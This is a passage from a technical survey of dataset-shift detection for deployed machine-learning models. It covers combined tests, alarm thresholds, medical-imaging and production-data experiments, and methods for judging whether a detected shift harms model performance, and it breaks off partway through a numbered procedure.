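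An alarm from any of these tests does not prove an attack. Zhou and colleagues point out that a harmless shift can also set off their test if it alters the same properties of the features. A new camera might cause such a shift. The high detection rates come from experiments in which the attacker did not account for the detector. The benchmark detectors assume a non-adversarial setting, since an attacker who knows the representation could alter the input without changing the representation. When Zhou and colleagues tested their own statistics against attacks that accounted for the detector, the variance statistic's detection rate with 50 images fell from 1.00 to 0.61, while USAD's stayed at 1.00. With 10 images, USAD's rate fell to 0.82.

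## Combining detectors and setting alarm thresholds

People who monitor a deployed model do not know which kind of shift will come next. On tabular data, the soft prediction test is best at detecting changes in class proportions, but the feature test on raw columns is much better at detecting selection bias. Running both covers more kinds of shift, but each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm, as does each daily rerun of the same test. The alarm threshold therefore has to account for the total number of tests run.

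### Pairs of tests on tabular data

Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt built three combined detectors for their 2021 benchmark. One pairs the soft prediction test with the feature test on raw columns, and another pairs it with the domain classifier. Both split the significance level between their two tests with the Bonferroni correction. The third is a domain classifier that receives the deployed model's predictions as extra columns. All three use a significance level fitted to each dataset.

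The table gives detection rates for 1,000 rows. The last row gives the overall accuracy, which also counts one unshifted case per dataset.

| Shift | Soft prediction test | Feature test | Soft prediction + feature | Soft prediction + domain classifier | Domain classifier with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knock-out | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Only one class left | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
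| Small noise | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Zeroth-order attack | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Boundary attack | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Joint subsampling | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Feature-by-feature subsampling | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Combining the soft prediction and feature tests gives the highest accuracy at every batch size, from 0.22 with 10 rows to 0.83 with 2,000. The combination is only modestly more accurate than the feature test alone, because the feature test already detects most noise and selection bias.

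Adding the predictions to the domain classifier made it slightly less accurate than the plain domain classifier (0.66), mainly because its detection rate on feature-by-feature subsampling fell from 0.70 to 0.17. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt do not explain this drop.

Pairing two tests requires few extra examples when one of them suits the shift. By the sample-size formula behind the dilution rule, a KS test on K variables needs a number of examples proportional to ln(2K/α). With ten variables, halving α from 0.05 to 0.025 to allow for two tests raises this term from 5.99 to 6.68, so the test needs about 12% more examples. Relying on the wrong test alone can hurt detection far more. The feature test detected all of the under-sampling shifts, but the soft prediction test alone missed more than half of them.

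### A threshold fitted to the source data

The three combined detectors set their significance level by experiment:

1. Split the source data at random into two samples.
2. Run the detector on the two samples and record the p-value.
3. Repeat this 100 times with new splits.
4. Use the 5% quantile of the recorded p-values, roughly the fifth smallest, as the significance level.

Neither sample in this experiment has shifted, so any alarm would be false. The chosen level therefore gives a false alarm rate of about 5% on that dataset, even if the p-values depart from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1 that theory assumes.

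For the soft prediction test on tables with two classes, the Bonferroni level is 0.025, but the fitted level averaged 0.089. The two KS tests give the same result on such tables, so they need no Bonferroni correction and a level of 0.05 is justified. Repeated values may explain why the fitted level was even higher. The KS formula assumes that values rarely coincide, but a random forest can give thousands of rows the same probability, which makes the p-values too large. In the credit card table, the forest probably gives nearly every payment a fraud probability close to zero, so two unshifted samples barely differ and the p-value is close to 1. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt saw this pattern in their three most unbalanced tables, and a few very high fitted levels would raise the average.

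A quantile from 100 splits is imprecise. If the p-values were independent, the true false alarm rate at the fitted level could lie anywhere between about 2% and 10%. With 1,000 splits, the range would narrow to about 4% to 6%. The real uncertainty is larger because the splits reuse the same rows, which makes the p-values dependent.

The table of detection rates compares single tests at the usual level with pairs at a fitted level, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from pairing and how much from the threshold. The joint subsampling results suggest that the threshold matters. A pair at the usual level raises an alarm only when at least one of its members would have done so alone, so its detection rate should not exceed the sum of its members' rates, about 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.24, but the fitted pair reached 0.34.

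Fitting the threshold improved the pair's average rank from 3.50 to 2.36 in a comparison of six combined detectors. It improved the feature test's average rank by about as much, from 3.51 to 2.29, in a separate comparison of six single detectors. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt did not compare the fitted pair with a fitted feature test, so the benefit of pairing alone is unknown.

The pair may also have raised more false alarms than intended. Its ten detection rates average 0.75, so with no false alarms its accuracy would be about 0.78. The published accuracy is 0.75, which would fit false alarms on roughly a quarter of the unshifted tables. This estimate is rough because the same calculation is off by 0.01 for the feature test alone.

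### Adding up weak evidence

The Bonferroni rule considers only the smallest p-value. Fisher's method instead adds up the evidence from all k tests:

S = −2 Σ_i ln p_i.

If there is no shift and the tests are independent, S follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. The two rules can disagree in both directions, as these examples with two tests at the 5% level show.

| The two p-values | Bonferroni rule (smaller one below 0.025) | Fisher's combined p-value |
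|---|---|---|
| 0.04 and 0.06 | No alarm | 0.017, alarm |
| 0.01 and 0.90 | Alarm | 0.051, no alarm |

Fisher's method works better when both tests respond weakly, and the Bonferroni rule works better when only one responds.

Two tests on the same data are rarely independent, so Fisher's method can count the same evidence twice. Dadalto and colleagues use a correction by Brown, which replaces the chi-squared distribution with c χ²(k′), where

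c = Var(S) / (2 E[S]) and k′ = 2 E[S]² / Var(S).

For two independent tests, S has mean 4 and variance 8, so c = 1 and k′ = 4, as in the uncorrected method. For two tests that always return the same p-value, the variance is 16, so c = 2 and k′ = 2. S is then twice the statistic of a single test, and the duplicate adds no evidence.

Dadalto and colleagues combined 14 scores that measure how unfamiliar an image looks to a classifier, then tested the combinations on windows of three images. Given one shifted and one unshifted window, Fisher's method ranked the shifted one as more unusual 94.3% of the time when the shift was to drawings, paintings and other renditions of familiar objects, and 95.7% of the time when it was to new kinds of object. The smallest-p-value rule did worse (82.0% and 81.5%) than the best single score (92.2% and 95.5%).

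This result may not carry over to a prediction test paired with a feature test. The 14 scores come from the same classifier and most respond to both shifts, but often only one of two complementary tests responds, as in the second row of the table. Neither Dadalto and colleagues nor Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt compared the two rules on a complementary pair.

### Prediction tests and feature tests on medical images

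Medical images provide clearer evidence for pairing. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) used two collections of chest X-rays (RSNA Pneumonia and PadChest), the mammograms in EMBED, and a set of retinal photographs assembled from three public sources. The researchers created label shift by changing the share of each diagnosis, and covariate shift by changing the share of women or of images from a particular scanner or source. They repeated each experiment 200 times.

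The prediction test was the soft prediction test on the deployed model, a ResNet-50. The feature test was MMD on 32 principal components of a neural network's features. Roschewitz and colleagues tried features from a network with random weights, the deployed model, a network trained on labelled everyday photographs, and several self-supervised networks. Self-supervised networks learn from images without labels, for instance by learning to recognise when two altered images come from the same picture.

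The prediction test was clearly better at detecting label shift. Even with 1,000 images, the feature tests detected on average less than half of these shifts. The result reversed for covariate shift. When the share of chest X-rays from women changed, the prediction test detected under 5% of the changes, no more than its false alarm rate. The feature test with self-supervised features detected 85% of them with 250 images and all of them with 1,000.

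The choice of network mattered for detecting subtle shifts. When the share of women in the RSNA images fell from 44% to 25%, neither the deployed model's features nor those of the network trained on labelled photographs revealed the change, even in large batches. A network trained to recognise pneumonia may discard information that doesn't help with that task. Self-supervised networks trained on everyday photographs worked about as well as those trained on medical images, and sometimes better, so a hospital would not need to train its own.

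Roschewitz and colleagues combined the two tests. A model with C classes gives C p-values from the KS tests and one from MMD, and the Bonferroni correction covers all C + 1. With 1,000 images, the combination detected nearly every kind of shift in every dataset more than 80% of the time. It used no fitted threshold, so the improvement comes only from combining the tests.

False alarm rates stayed near 5%, except on EMBED, where the prediction test, and therefore the pair, raised somewhat more. Roschewitz and colleagues attribute the excess to very unequal class sizes in small samples. Another possible cause is that each exam contains four mammograms of the same patient, whose predicted probabilities are probably similar. The KS formula treats them as independent and so underestimates the random variation. The MMD test avoided this problem by reshuffling whole exams. Fitting a threshold by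 splitting the source data by exam would also avoid it.

### Naming the type of shift

Knowing the type of shift helps to choose a remedy. Adjusting a model's probabilities can correct for label shift, but the same adjustment can make the model worse if a new scanner caused the change. Roschewitz and colleagues use the different strengths of the two tests to tell the causes apart. Their method relies on the fact that label shift leaves p(x | y), the distribution of images within each class, unchanged. (Their definition prints p(y | x) by mistake.)

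1. Run the pair of tests. If neither finds a difference, report no shift.
2. Estimate the class proportions in the target data from the model's probabilities, without labels.
3. Resample the source data so that its class proportions match the estimate.
4. Repeat the feature test with the resampled source data. If the difference has disappeared, report label shift.
5. If the difference remains, covariate shift is present. Compare the prediction test before and after resampling. If it found a difference before but not after, report both label shift and covariate shift. Otherwise, report covariate shift alone.

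Step 2 looks for the ratios w(y) of target to source class proportions. Dividing by q(x) / p(x) = Σ_j w(j) p(j | x), the ratio given earlier for label shift, undoes the shift, so for every class i the correct ratios satisfy

p(i) = (1/m) Σ_x p(i | x) / Σ_j w(j) p(j | x),

where the first sum covers the m target images. Suppose 10% of source patients and 30% of target patients are ill, and the model is perfect. The ratio for ill patients is 3, and 0.30/3 gives back the source share of 0.10.

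The table shows how often the procedure named the shift correctly. Where a row covers several datasets, the figure is an average.

| Actual shift | Dataset | Images tested | Correctly named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | All | 500 | 85% |
| Label shift | All | 1,000 | 95% |
| Scanner or source | PadChest, EMBED, retinal | 500 (EMBED: 250 exams) | 89% |
| Share of women and label shift | RSNA | 1,000 | 97% |
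| Share of women and label shift | PadChest | 1,000 | 75% |
| Scanner or source and label shift | Retinal | 1,000 | 100% |
| Scanner or source and label shift | EMBED | 1,000 | 79% |
| Scanner or source and label shift | PadChest | 1,000 | 77% |
| Covariate and label shift, overall | All | 1,000 | 85% |

When only the share of women changed, the procedure with 500 chest X-rays was right more than 90% of the time at all but one level of change.

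The procedure can go wrong when a covariate shift also changes the model's probabilities. A new scanner that makes healthy lungs look slightly cloudy would raise the estimated share of pneumonia in step 2. If the resampled source data then produced similar probabilities, step 5 would report a rise in pneumonia that had not happened. If a real rise in pneumonia coincided with a new scanner, the probabilities might still differ after resampling, and the procedure would report only the covariate shift. Errors of this second kind may explain some of the lower figures for PadChest and EMBED. Step 4 also treats finding no difference as evidence, so a batch too small to reveal a covariate shift can make the procedure wrongly report label shift.

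The method also cannot distinguish covariate shifts caused by new patients from those caused by new equipment. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest checking records such as patients' ages and scanner models to identify the cause.

### A production table with 137.5 million rows

The medical experiments used at most a few thousand images at a time. Pullu and colleagues tested five detectors on the table that feeds Trendyol's live recommendation system. The table has no true outcome column, so they made one. A row's label starts as 1 if its collection of products has any visual similarity to the item the collection is based on, which is true of 22% of rows. The simulated drift moves some labels towards a rule based on text similarity, which labels 45% of rows 1. At full strength, the strong drift changes about 26% of the labels and the weak drift about 1.4%. The other ten columns don't change.

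Pullu and colleagues divided the table into 50 blocks of about 2.75 million rows and compared each block, or its first rows, with a fixed reference sample. The drift began in the 30th block. The eight scenarios were strong and weak versions of sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring drift.

The KS test on single columns raised an alarm on every block in every scenario, including those without drift. Two columns caused this: an item identifier with about 5.9 million distinct values and an owner identifier with about 183,000. The test compared the first 10,000 rows of the reference table with the first 20,000 rows of each block, and the identifiers in these two samples differed systematically. The identifiers produced a gap of about 0.20 whether or not there was drift, while the drifting label produced a gap of about 0.06. With 11 columns and these sample sizes, a gap of 0.021 is enough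 for an alarm.

Fitting a threshold would not solve this problem, because a threshold above 0.20 would stop the false alarms but also hide the 0.06 gap in the label. Exact MMD on samples of 3,000 rows and KS tests on random projections did hardly better, with false alarm rates of 98% and 100%. Pullu and colleagues suggest drawing both samples the same way or removing the identifiers, but they have not yet tested either.

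The fast version of MMD based on random Fourier features did much better. Pullu and colleagues set its threshold at the 99th percentile of the statistic over the 29 undrifted blocks of one scenario, rounded up to 0.003, and applied it to all eight scenarios. Under strong drift, the test had an average detection rate of 80.4% and a false alarm rate of 3.2%. The detection rate was 95% for sudden drift, 83% for recurring drift, and 71% each for gradual and incremental drift. Under weak drift, it was zero for all four patterns, which brought the average over all eight scenarios down to 40.2%.

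The 3.2% comes from a single block that raised an alarm in each scenario. The simulated drift had not yet begun in that block, but its collections are on average 19% larger than in the reference data and 13% fewer labels are 1, so the alarm correctly detected a natural difference. The threshold would have been much lower without this block, because the 99th percentile of 29 values depends almost entirely on the largest.

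A lower threshold might not have revealed the weak drift. The weak drift changes labels about 18 times less often than the strong drift, so by the dilution rule its squared MMD should be about 18² = 324 times smaller. A statistic of 0.005 under strong drift would correspond to about 0.000015 under weak drift, well below the average of 0.0002 for the undrifted blocks.

Natural variation between blocks also limits simpler tests. At full strength, the weak drift raises the share of positive labels by about 0.57 percentage points, more than four times the standard error with 100,000 reference rows. A test on the label column alone could detect this increase if the blocks were otherwise identical. But even the two blocks next to the unusual one may differ from the reference by up to 0.4 points without any drift, and more rows would not remove that difference.

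An alarm threshold that hasn't been fitted can cause many false alarms. This happened with the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares two samples along many random directions and averages the results. With a fixed threshold of 0.05, it detected 83% of the strongly drifted blocks, but its false alarm rate was about 10%. On unshifted images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the same threshold gave false alarm rates between 50% and 100%.

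These results come from one run per scenario on one table. Each detection rate is based on only 21 drifted blocks, or 12 for recurring drift. The 71% rate for gradual drift therefore has a 95% confidence interval from 50% to 86%.

### Speed and settings of ready-made tools

Many teams use a monitoring library instead of writing their own tests. In November 2026, Almansour and Tonguz compared three open-source libraries on aerial photographs. Alibi-Detect and NannyML supplied tests for windows of images, and PyTorch-OOD supplied scores for single images. These tests and scores all used features or outputs from the same trained classifiers.

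The KS test was the only method run from both window libraries, and it was faster in Alibi-Detect than in NannyML. Alibi-Detect's MMD test needs more arithmetic than tests that ran on a CPU, but it took less time because it ran on a GPU. The single-image scores took 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds per image.

These times don't include collecting the window. A drone that takes one photograph per second needs about a minute to fill a window of 64, so a few milliseconds of computing hardly matter. A drone that has to avoid obstacles cannot wait that long, which favours single-image scores despite their lower accuracy.

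Almansour and Tonguz counted alarms only on shifted windows, so a higher detection rate in their results could mean that a library's test is more sensitive or just that its threshold is looser. A user could find out which by running each test on random splits of the source data, where any alarm is false.

### Testing every day

A test at the 5% level that runs once a day on unshifted data raises an average of 0.05 × 365 ≈ 18 false alarms a year. If the days are independent, the chance of a 30-day month without a false alarm is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. An engineer who investigates this many false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

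Dividing the significance level by the number of planned tests limits the chance of any false alarm over the whole period, as *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) proves for a monitor with a fixed review schedule. For a daily test over one year, the level falls from 0.05 to 0.00014. A KS test on ten class probabilities then needs about twice as many examples per day to detect the same gap. A permutation test also needs more computation, because its smallest possible p-value depends on the number of reshuffles. With 999 reshuffles the smallest p-value is 0.001, so a level of 0.00014 requires about 7,300.

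Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, counted false alarms over 30 simulated days without drift. Each day's batch came at random from the Adult Income dataset, which has 14 feature columns. One of the detectors was the population stability index (PSI), which is common in credit scoring. It sorts each column into bins and computes

PSI = Σ_i (q_i − p_i) ln(q_i / p_i),

where p_i and q_i are the shares of source and target rows in bin i. Singh used ten bins and the customary alarm threshold of 0.2. The table gives the average number of days with a false alarm.

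| Rows per day | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| KS test on each column | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

PSI's 0.2 threshold doesn't change with batch size. With ten bins and a large reference sample, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 9/n for n target rows. That average is 0.18 with 50 rows, so at least one of 14 columns will usually exceed the threshold. With 200 rows, it is only 0.045.

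The KS test raised false alarms on fewer days than expected, since fourteen independent tests at the 5% level would raise at least one on about 15 of the 30 days. Singh reports that the Bonferroni correction reduced the false alarms, but the published counts are identical with and without it. The software may have already applied the correction in both cases, in which case this experiment does not measure its effect.

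A low false alarm rate is useful only if the detector also catches drift. Singh gradually increased the ages in the dataset by 20 years. With 200 rows per day, the KS test raised an alarm on 90% of the drifting days and PSI on 84%. MMD with default settings never did. The columns with the largest numbers probably dominated the distances it computes between rows, so the change in age had little effect.

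Average run length is a more useful target for a monitor that runs indefinitely, because there is no fixed number of tests by which to divide the significance level. It is the expected time until a false alarm when nothing has changed, which is 20 days for independent daily tests at the 5% level. In *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021) show that common approximations can produce run lengths far from the intended one. They set thresholds by simulation and let them change over time so that the chance of a false alarm is the same at every step.

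Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, treat monitoring as a series of bets. Before each new example X_t arrives, the monitor chooses a function f_t that it expects to take larger values after a shift. The return on the bet is

r_t = f_t(X_t) − (1/m) Σ_i f_t(Z_i),

where Z_1, …, Z_m are m unshifted calibration examples. The monitor's total wealth then becomes

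M_t = (1 + M_{t−1})(1 + λ_t r_t), with M_0 = 0.

The stake λ_t is small enough that no single loss can use up all the wealth. The monitor raises an alarm when M_t reaches 1/α.

The 1 in the formula is new money added at every step. Without a shift, the bets neither gain nor lose on average, so the expected wealth after t examples is t. Reaching a wealth of 1/α therefore takes at least 1/α examples on average. With α = 0.001, the average run length is at least 1,000 examples. After a shift, the bets start to win and the wealth grows much faster.

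The monitor may use all past examples to choose its next function, since it places each bet before observing the result. This lets it learn what the shift looks like while it is running, which a KS test on fixed variables cannot do. The guarantee is exact only if we know the average of f_t without a shift, and the calibration examples only estimate it. In the experiments, 30 calibration examples were enough to keep false alarms under control. On three streams of text and images, the monitors that kept learning detected shifts sooner than fixed ones at the same false alarm level.

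## Deciding whether a detected shift harms a deployed model

An alarm can be correct and still require no action. For example, a new scanner may make every X-ray slightly brighter without changing the model's accuracy, and retraining the model would then waste time and money. A shift is harmful if it lowers the model's performance by more than a tolerance the user has chosen.

Dolin and colleagues treat harm as a separate hypothesis test. Their null hypothesis is M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ, where M₀ and M₁ are the model's performance on source and target data and τ is the tolerance. A shift detector's null hypothesis is that the two distributions are equal. Either hypothesis can be false while the other is true. Dolin and colleagues also cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

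### Why detectability and harm differ

Let e_p(x) be the probability that the model is wrong on input x in the source, and e_q(x) the same probability in the target. The model's error rate then changes by

∫ (q(x) − p(x)) e_p(x) dx + ∫ q(x) (e_q(x) − e_p(x)) dx.

The first integral is the effect of a change in the inputs. It is zero if the inputs move only between regions where the model errs equally often, no matter how far they move. A test on the inputs depends on q(x) − p(x) but not on e_p(x), so it can raise an alarm even when this integral is zero.

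The second integral is the effect of a change in the relation between input and label. It can be large even if q(x) = p(x), as in strict concept shift. If every label in a two-class problem flips, a model that was right 90% of the time is now right 10% of the time on the same inputs.

Under covariate shift only the first integral remains, and it cannot exceed the total variation distance between the input distributions. A covariate shift that alters 5% of the images raises the error rate by at most five percentage points. Under label shift, the distance between the class proportions sets a similar limit. Removing half the examples of one of ten equally common classes, which detectors often miss, changes the error rate by at most 4.7 points. No such limit applies when every image changes slightly, which is why adversarial perturbations can ruin a model's accuracy.

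### Harmless shifts that tests detect

Rabanser and colleagues detected a shift in MNIST caused by the slant of the sixes in its training set, but found that it does not harm the classifier. They also tested COIL-100, a set of photographs of objects from many angles. The target data showed each object from the opposite side, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer, so they considered it safe to use on the new angles.

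Ginsberg (2023) reports in *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models* that blacking out the corners of MNIST images left a small neural network's accuracy near 100%, probably because the digits are in the centre and the network had learned to ignore the corners. Whether a shift is harmful depends on the model as well as the data, because a different model trained on the same images might use the corners and lose accuracy under the same shift.

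### Harm that tests on the inputs miss

Pullu and colleagues tested detectors on 20 artificial data streams from five families. In each stream, the labeling rule changes but the input distribution does not. The detectors compared the first half of each stream with the second half. The table gives the share of streams in which the detectors detected the change.

| Test | SEA | SINE | STAGGER | MIXED | Random Tree |
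|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on single features | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| KS test on each column, labels included | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| MMD and projection tests on all columns, labels included | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The tests on single features detected shift only in the Random Tree streams, where a bug in the data generator alters a class column whenever the labeling rule changes. The column-by-column KS test failed on SINE and MIXED even though it had the labels, probably because the share of positive labels stays the same there. If half of the examples are positive and the rule reverses, half are still positive, and only the pairing of inputs and labels has changed. MMD and the projection tests combine the columns, so they can detect a new pairing.

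These results require true labels. Pullu and colleagues suggest that the label column may hold the model's own output in deployment, but a fixed model's output cannot reveal strict concept shift.

The labels are also expensive. When Pullu and colleagues scanned the streams for the time of the change, they used two windows of 5,000 labelled examples each. With 5,000 labels, a user could measure the accuracy of a 90% accurate model to within about 0.8 percentage points, and so check directly whether the shift had harmed it.

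Some harmful shifts do change the inputs, but not obviously. Ginsberg describes heart disease data from four patient databases, two used as source and two as target. Charts of the nine variables look much alike for source and target, but a small neural network's AUC fell from 0.85 on the source to 0.42 on the target. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one, so 0.42 is worse than guessing.

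### Labelling the most target-like examples

When a domain classifier detects a shift, its confidence scores can show which examples to label. Rabanser and colleagues proposed this procedure in 2019:

1. Rank the target examples by the domain classifier's confidence that they come from the target.
2. Obtain true labels for the highest-ranked examples.
3. Measure the deployed model's accuracy on them.
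4. Treat the shift as harmful if this accuracy is lower than the source accuracy by more than a chosen amount.

In their experiments, Rabanser and colleagues could approximate a model's accuracy on the target data well with 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than there were target examples, or 10 to 100 labels for 10,000 images. Their procedure classified a medium rotation, displacement and zoom of MNIST digits as harmful and a shift involving leaning sixes as harmless. They acknowledge that having someone who can label the examples correctly is a strong assumption.

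The procedure's main weakness is that the highest-ranked examples are not a random sample of the target. At the January clinic, where about 8.3% of patients are ill and the model misses 40% of them, the most target-like X-rays are those that show pneumonia. The model is about 60% accurate on these X-rays but 96.6% accurate on all January patients. The procedure therefore measures accuracy on the part of the data that has changed, which can be much lower than overall accuracy.

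The procedure can also miss a harmful shift. Suppose a new scanner leaves a harmless mark on half of the images, and a faulty cable blurs another 2% so badly that the model fails on them. If the mark is easier to recognise than the blur, the top-ranked images will all carry the mark, and the procedure will find no harm. The procedure also never starts if a shift leaves the inputs unchanged, because the domain classifier detects no shift.

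The small number of labels adds random error. For a model with 90% accuracy, the 95% margin is about 6 points with 100 labels and 19 points with 10. A random sample of 100 target images has the same 6-point margin and no bias, but if only 1% of target images have changed, the sample will contain about one changed image.

### Chest X-rays before and during the pandemic

Kore and colleagues studied a natural shift, the arrival of COVID-19 at the Canadian hospital system in March 2020. They had 239,235 chest X-rays from 2016 to 2020 and a classifier for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. At each step they compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from a later one, leaving a 30-day gap between the periods. Their detector ran MMD on an autoencoder's features combined with the classifier's outputs.

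The detector raised delayed alarms for the first wave and for its end, but the classifier's AUC, averaged over the 14 findings, barely changed. The AUC also stayed stable for most of the simulated increases in particular patient groups, many of which the detectors caught. A test on the classifier's outputs alone was nearly as sensitive as the combined test.

Kore and colleagues conclude that monitoring performance is a poor way to detect data drift. Their results also show that a drift alarm does not reliably indicate average performance. However, a stable average does not prove that the shift was harmless. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings scored, so a failure to recognise it could not lower the AUC directly. A program extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and its accuracy may change if the patient population changes.

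Averaging scores across findings can also hide worse performance on particular ones. When Kore and colleagues increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the average scores changed by less than 3%. The scores for individual findings were more sensitive but noisy.

The AUC has a further limitation, which is that label shift cannot change it. It compares ill patients with healthy ones, and label shift leaves the images within each group the same. The clinic's model has the same AUC in August and January, but other measures change:

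| Measure | August | January |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 96.6% |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 60% | 99% |
| Ill patients missed, per 10,000 patients | 4 | 332 |

The January shift lowers accuracy, makes each flag more reliable and leaves many more ill patients without a diagnosis. Whether it counts as harmful depends on which measure the clinic has chosen.

Regular checks on a labelled sample can also miss a rise in errors. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that labels 90 male and 10 female cases every month, to match its patients. Suppose 8% of the model's alerts are wrong for men and 20% for women. The monthly check shows about 9% wrong alerts. If the hospital's patients become 90% female, the true figure rises to about 19%, but the check still shows 9%. A shift detector would help here, because its alarm would prompt the hospital to change the sample.

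### A controlled study of detection and harm

Badea and colleagues (October 2026) separated three properties of a shift: whether a test can detect it, whether it affects the model's outputs, and whether it worsens a chosen performance measure. They ran two public chest X-ray classifiers on 30 kinds of altered image, made by applying ten families of change, such as brightness, blur and rotation, at three strengths each. One MMD test used 64 principal components of the classifier's internal features, and another used its raw scores for five findings.

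The test on the internal features raised an alarm in 97% of the 60 combinations of model and alteration, while the test on the scores raised one in 52%. Each test raised one or two alarms in 30 trials on unaltered images, so a loose threshold does not explain the gap.

Badea and colleagues also built a shift that cannot harm the model. The last layer of the network computes the scores as z = Wh + b, where h is a list of 1,024 internal features. If a vector δ satisfies Wδ = 0, adding δ to h changes the features but not the scores. W has only 18 rows, so there are many such vectors. They applied three sizes of this change to both models. The feature test raised an alarm in all six cases, and the score test raised none.

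For the median real alteration, about 87% of the squared change in the features was in directions that don't affect the five scores computed by the last layer. This may explain part of the gap between 97% and 52%.

A feature test can also miss a shift that harms the model. In a follow-up with two other networks, Badea and colleagues changed the features just enough to add a constant to every score. The two larger constants triggered the score test on both networks and made the probabilities less accurate, but the feature test did not raise an alarm for any of the constants.

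Last, they tested whether the size of a test statistic predicts the amount of harm. For each statistic, they fitted a simple regression to predict harm on nine families of alteration with one model, then used it to predict the harm of the tenth family with the other model. The table gives the prediction error divided by the error of a baseline that always predicts the average harm, so values below 1 are better than the baseline. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. F1 combines precision with the share of positive cases that the model finds.

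| Statistic | Rise in Brier score | Fall in AUC | Fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average probabilities | 0.46 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| Change in average scores | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| MMD on probabilities | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| MMD on internal features | 1.11 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

No statistic is best for every measure. The change in average probabilities predicts the Brier score well, partly because both come from the same probabilities, but it predicts the AUC worse than the baseline does. MMD on the features has the opposite pattern. Badea and colleagues planned significance tests only for the Brier score, so the AUC and F1 columns are weaker evidence. In those tests, the first three statistics in the table beat the baseline and MMD on the features did not.

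The two main classifiers had AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the study's own minimum of 0.75. The two networks in the follow-up reached 0.77, and their results also showed that a detectable shift need not be harmful. All 30 alterations are artificial, so the prediction errors may not carry over to a real change of scanner or patients.

### Monitoring the error rate with a few labels

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, test for harm directly. They combine a few true labels with many labels guessed by a second model. At each step the monitor receives n labelled examples (x_i, y_i) and N unlabelled ones. The second model guesses a label ỹ for every example. If f is the deployed model and ℓ its loss, the estimated loss is

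(1/n) Σ_i ℓ(f(x_i), y_i) + η [ (1/N) Σ_j ℓ(f(x̃_j), ỹ_j) − (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(f(x_i), ỹ_i) ].

The first term uses only true labels. The bracketed term has an expected value of zero, so it adds no bias even if the guesses are bad. If the guesses are good, it cancels much of the random error in the first term. Suppose the model gets 15 of 100 labelled examples wrong. Its error rate measured against the guessed labels is 11% on the same 100 examples and 12% on 1,500 unlabelled ones. The labelled examples were apparently slightly easier than the unlabelled ones, and with η = 1 the estimate becomes 15 + 12 − 11 = 16%. The monitor chooses η from past data so that it relies less on the second model when that model is poor.

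The monitor then averages the estimates over all steps since deployment and calculates a lower confidence bound for this average. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds an upper bound on the source loss plus the tolerance. The bounds hold simultaneously at every step, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit. The experiments set this limit at 25%, far above the usual 5%.

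The experiments used one labelled and 15 unlabelled examples per step. The table gives the approximate step of the alarm.

| Task | True loss exceeds the limit | Combined monitor | True labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images with growing noise | 600 | 760 | 800 |
| Language model answering questions | 280 | 500 | 530 |

A third monitor, which used no true labels, never raised an alarm on the images during the experiment. The combined monitor saves a modest 30 to 40 labels, and it saves more with better guesses of the labels. On the question-answering task, the average alarm came at step 509 when a small language model guessed the labels and at step 450 when GPT-4.1 did.

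Averaging over the whole deployment makes the monitor slow to react after a long period of good performance. When the questions became harder all at once at step 200, the average passed the limit 80 steps later, a delay equal to 40% of the time before the change. The same deterioration after 10,000 good steps would take about 4,000 steps to pass the limit. The labelled examples must also be a random sample of current data, which is hard to get when labels arrive months late.

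### Reproducing the shift on labelled source data

If no current labels exist, a user can instead recreate the shift on old labeled data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that this requires knowing the cause of the shift. Its main example is a model that predicts which subscribers to a music service will cancel. Recorded listening activity may drop because subscribers are listening less, in which case they are more likely to cancel. It may also drop because a faulty join between two tables fills in zeros, in which case subscribers are behaving as before. The recorded column can look the same in both cases.

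Existing methods for estimating a model's performance after a shift each assume one cause. Importance weighting gives more weight to source rows that resemble the target, which suits a change in the users. Optimal transport moves the source values towards the target values and keeps their labels, which suits a data fault. In a simulation with the music service data, importance weighting's estimate of the model's F1 was off by 0.01 when users had changed and by 0.16 when the join had failed. Optimal transport's estimate was off by 0.41 when users had changed and by 0.05 when the join had failed.

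The method of Leest and colleagues handles both causes together:

1. Use the data pipeline's logs to find out which processing steps have changed, for example that age is now missing in 60% of rows.
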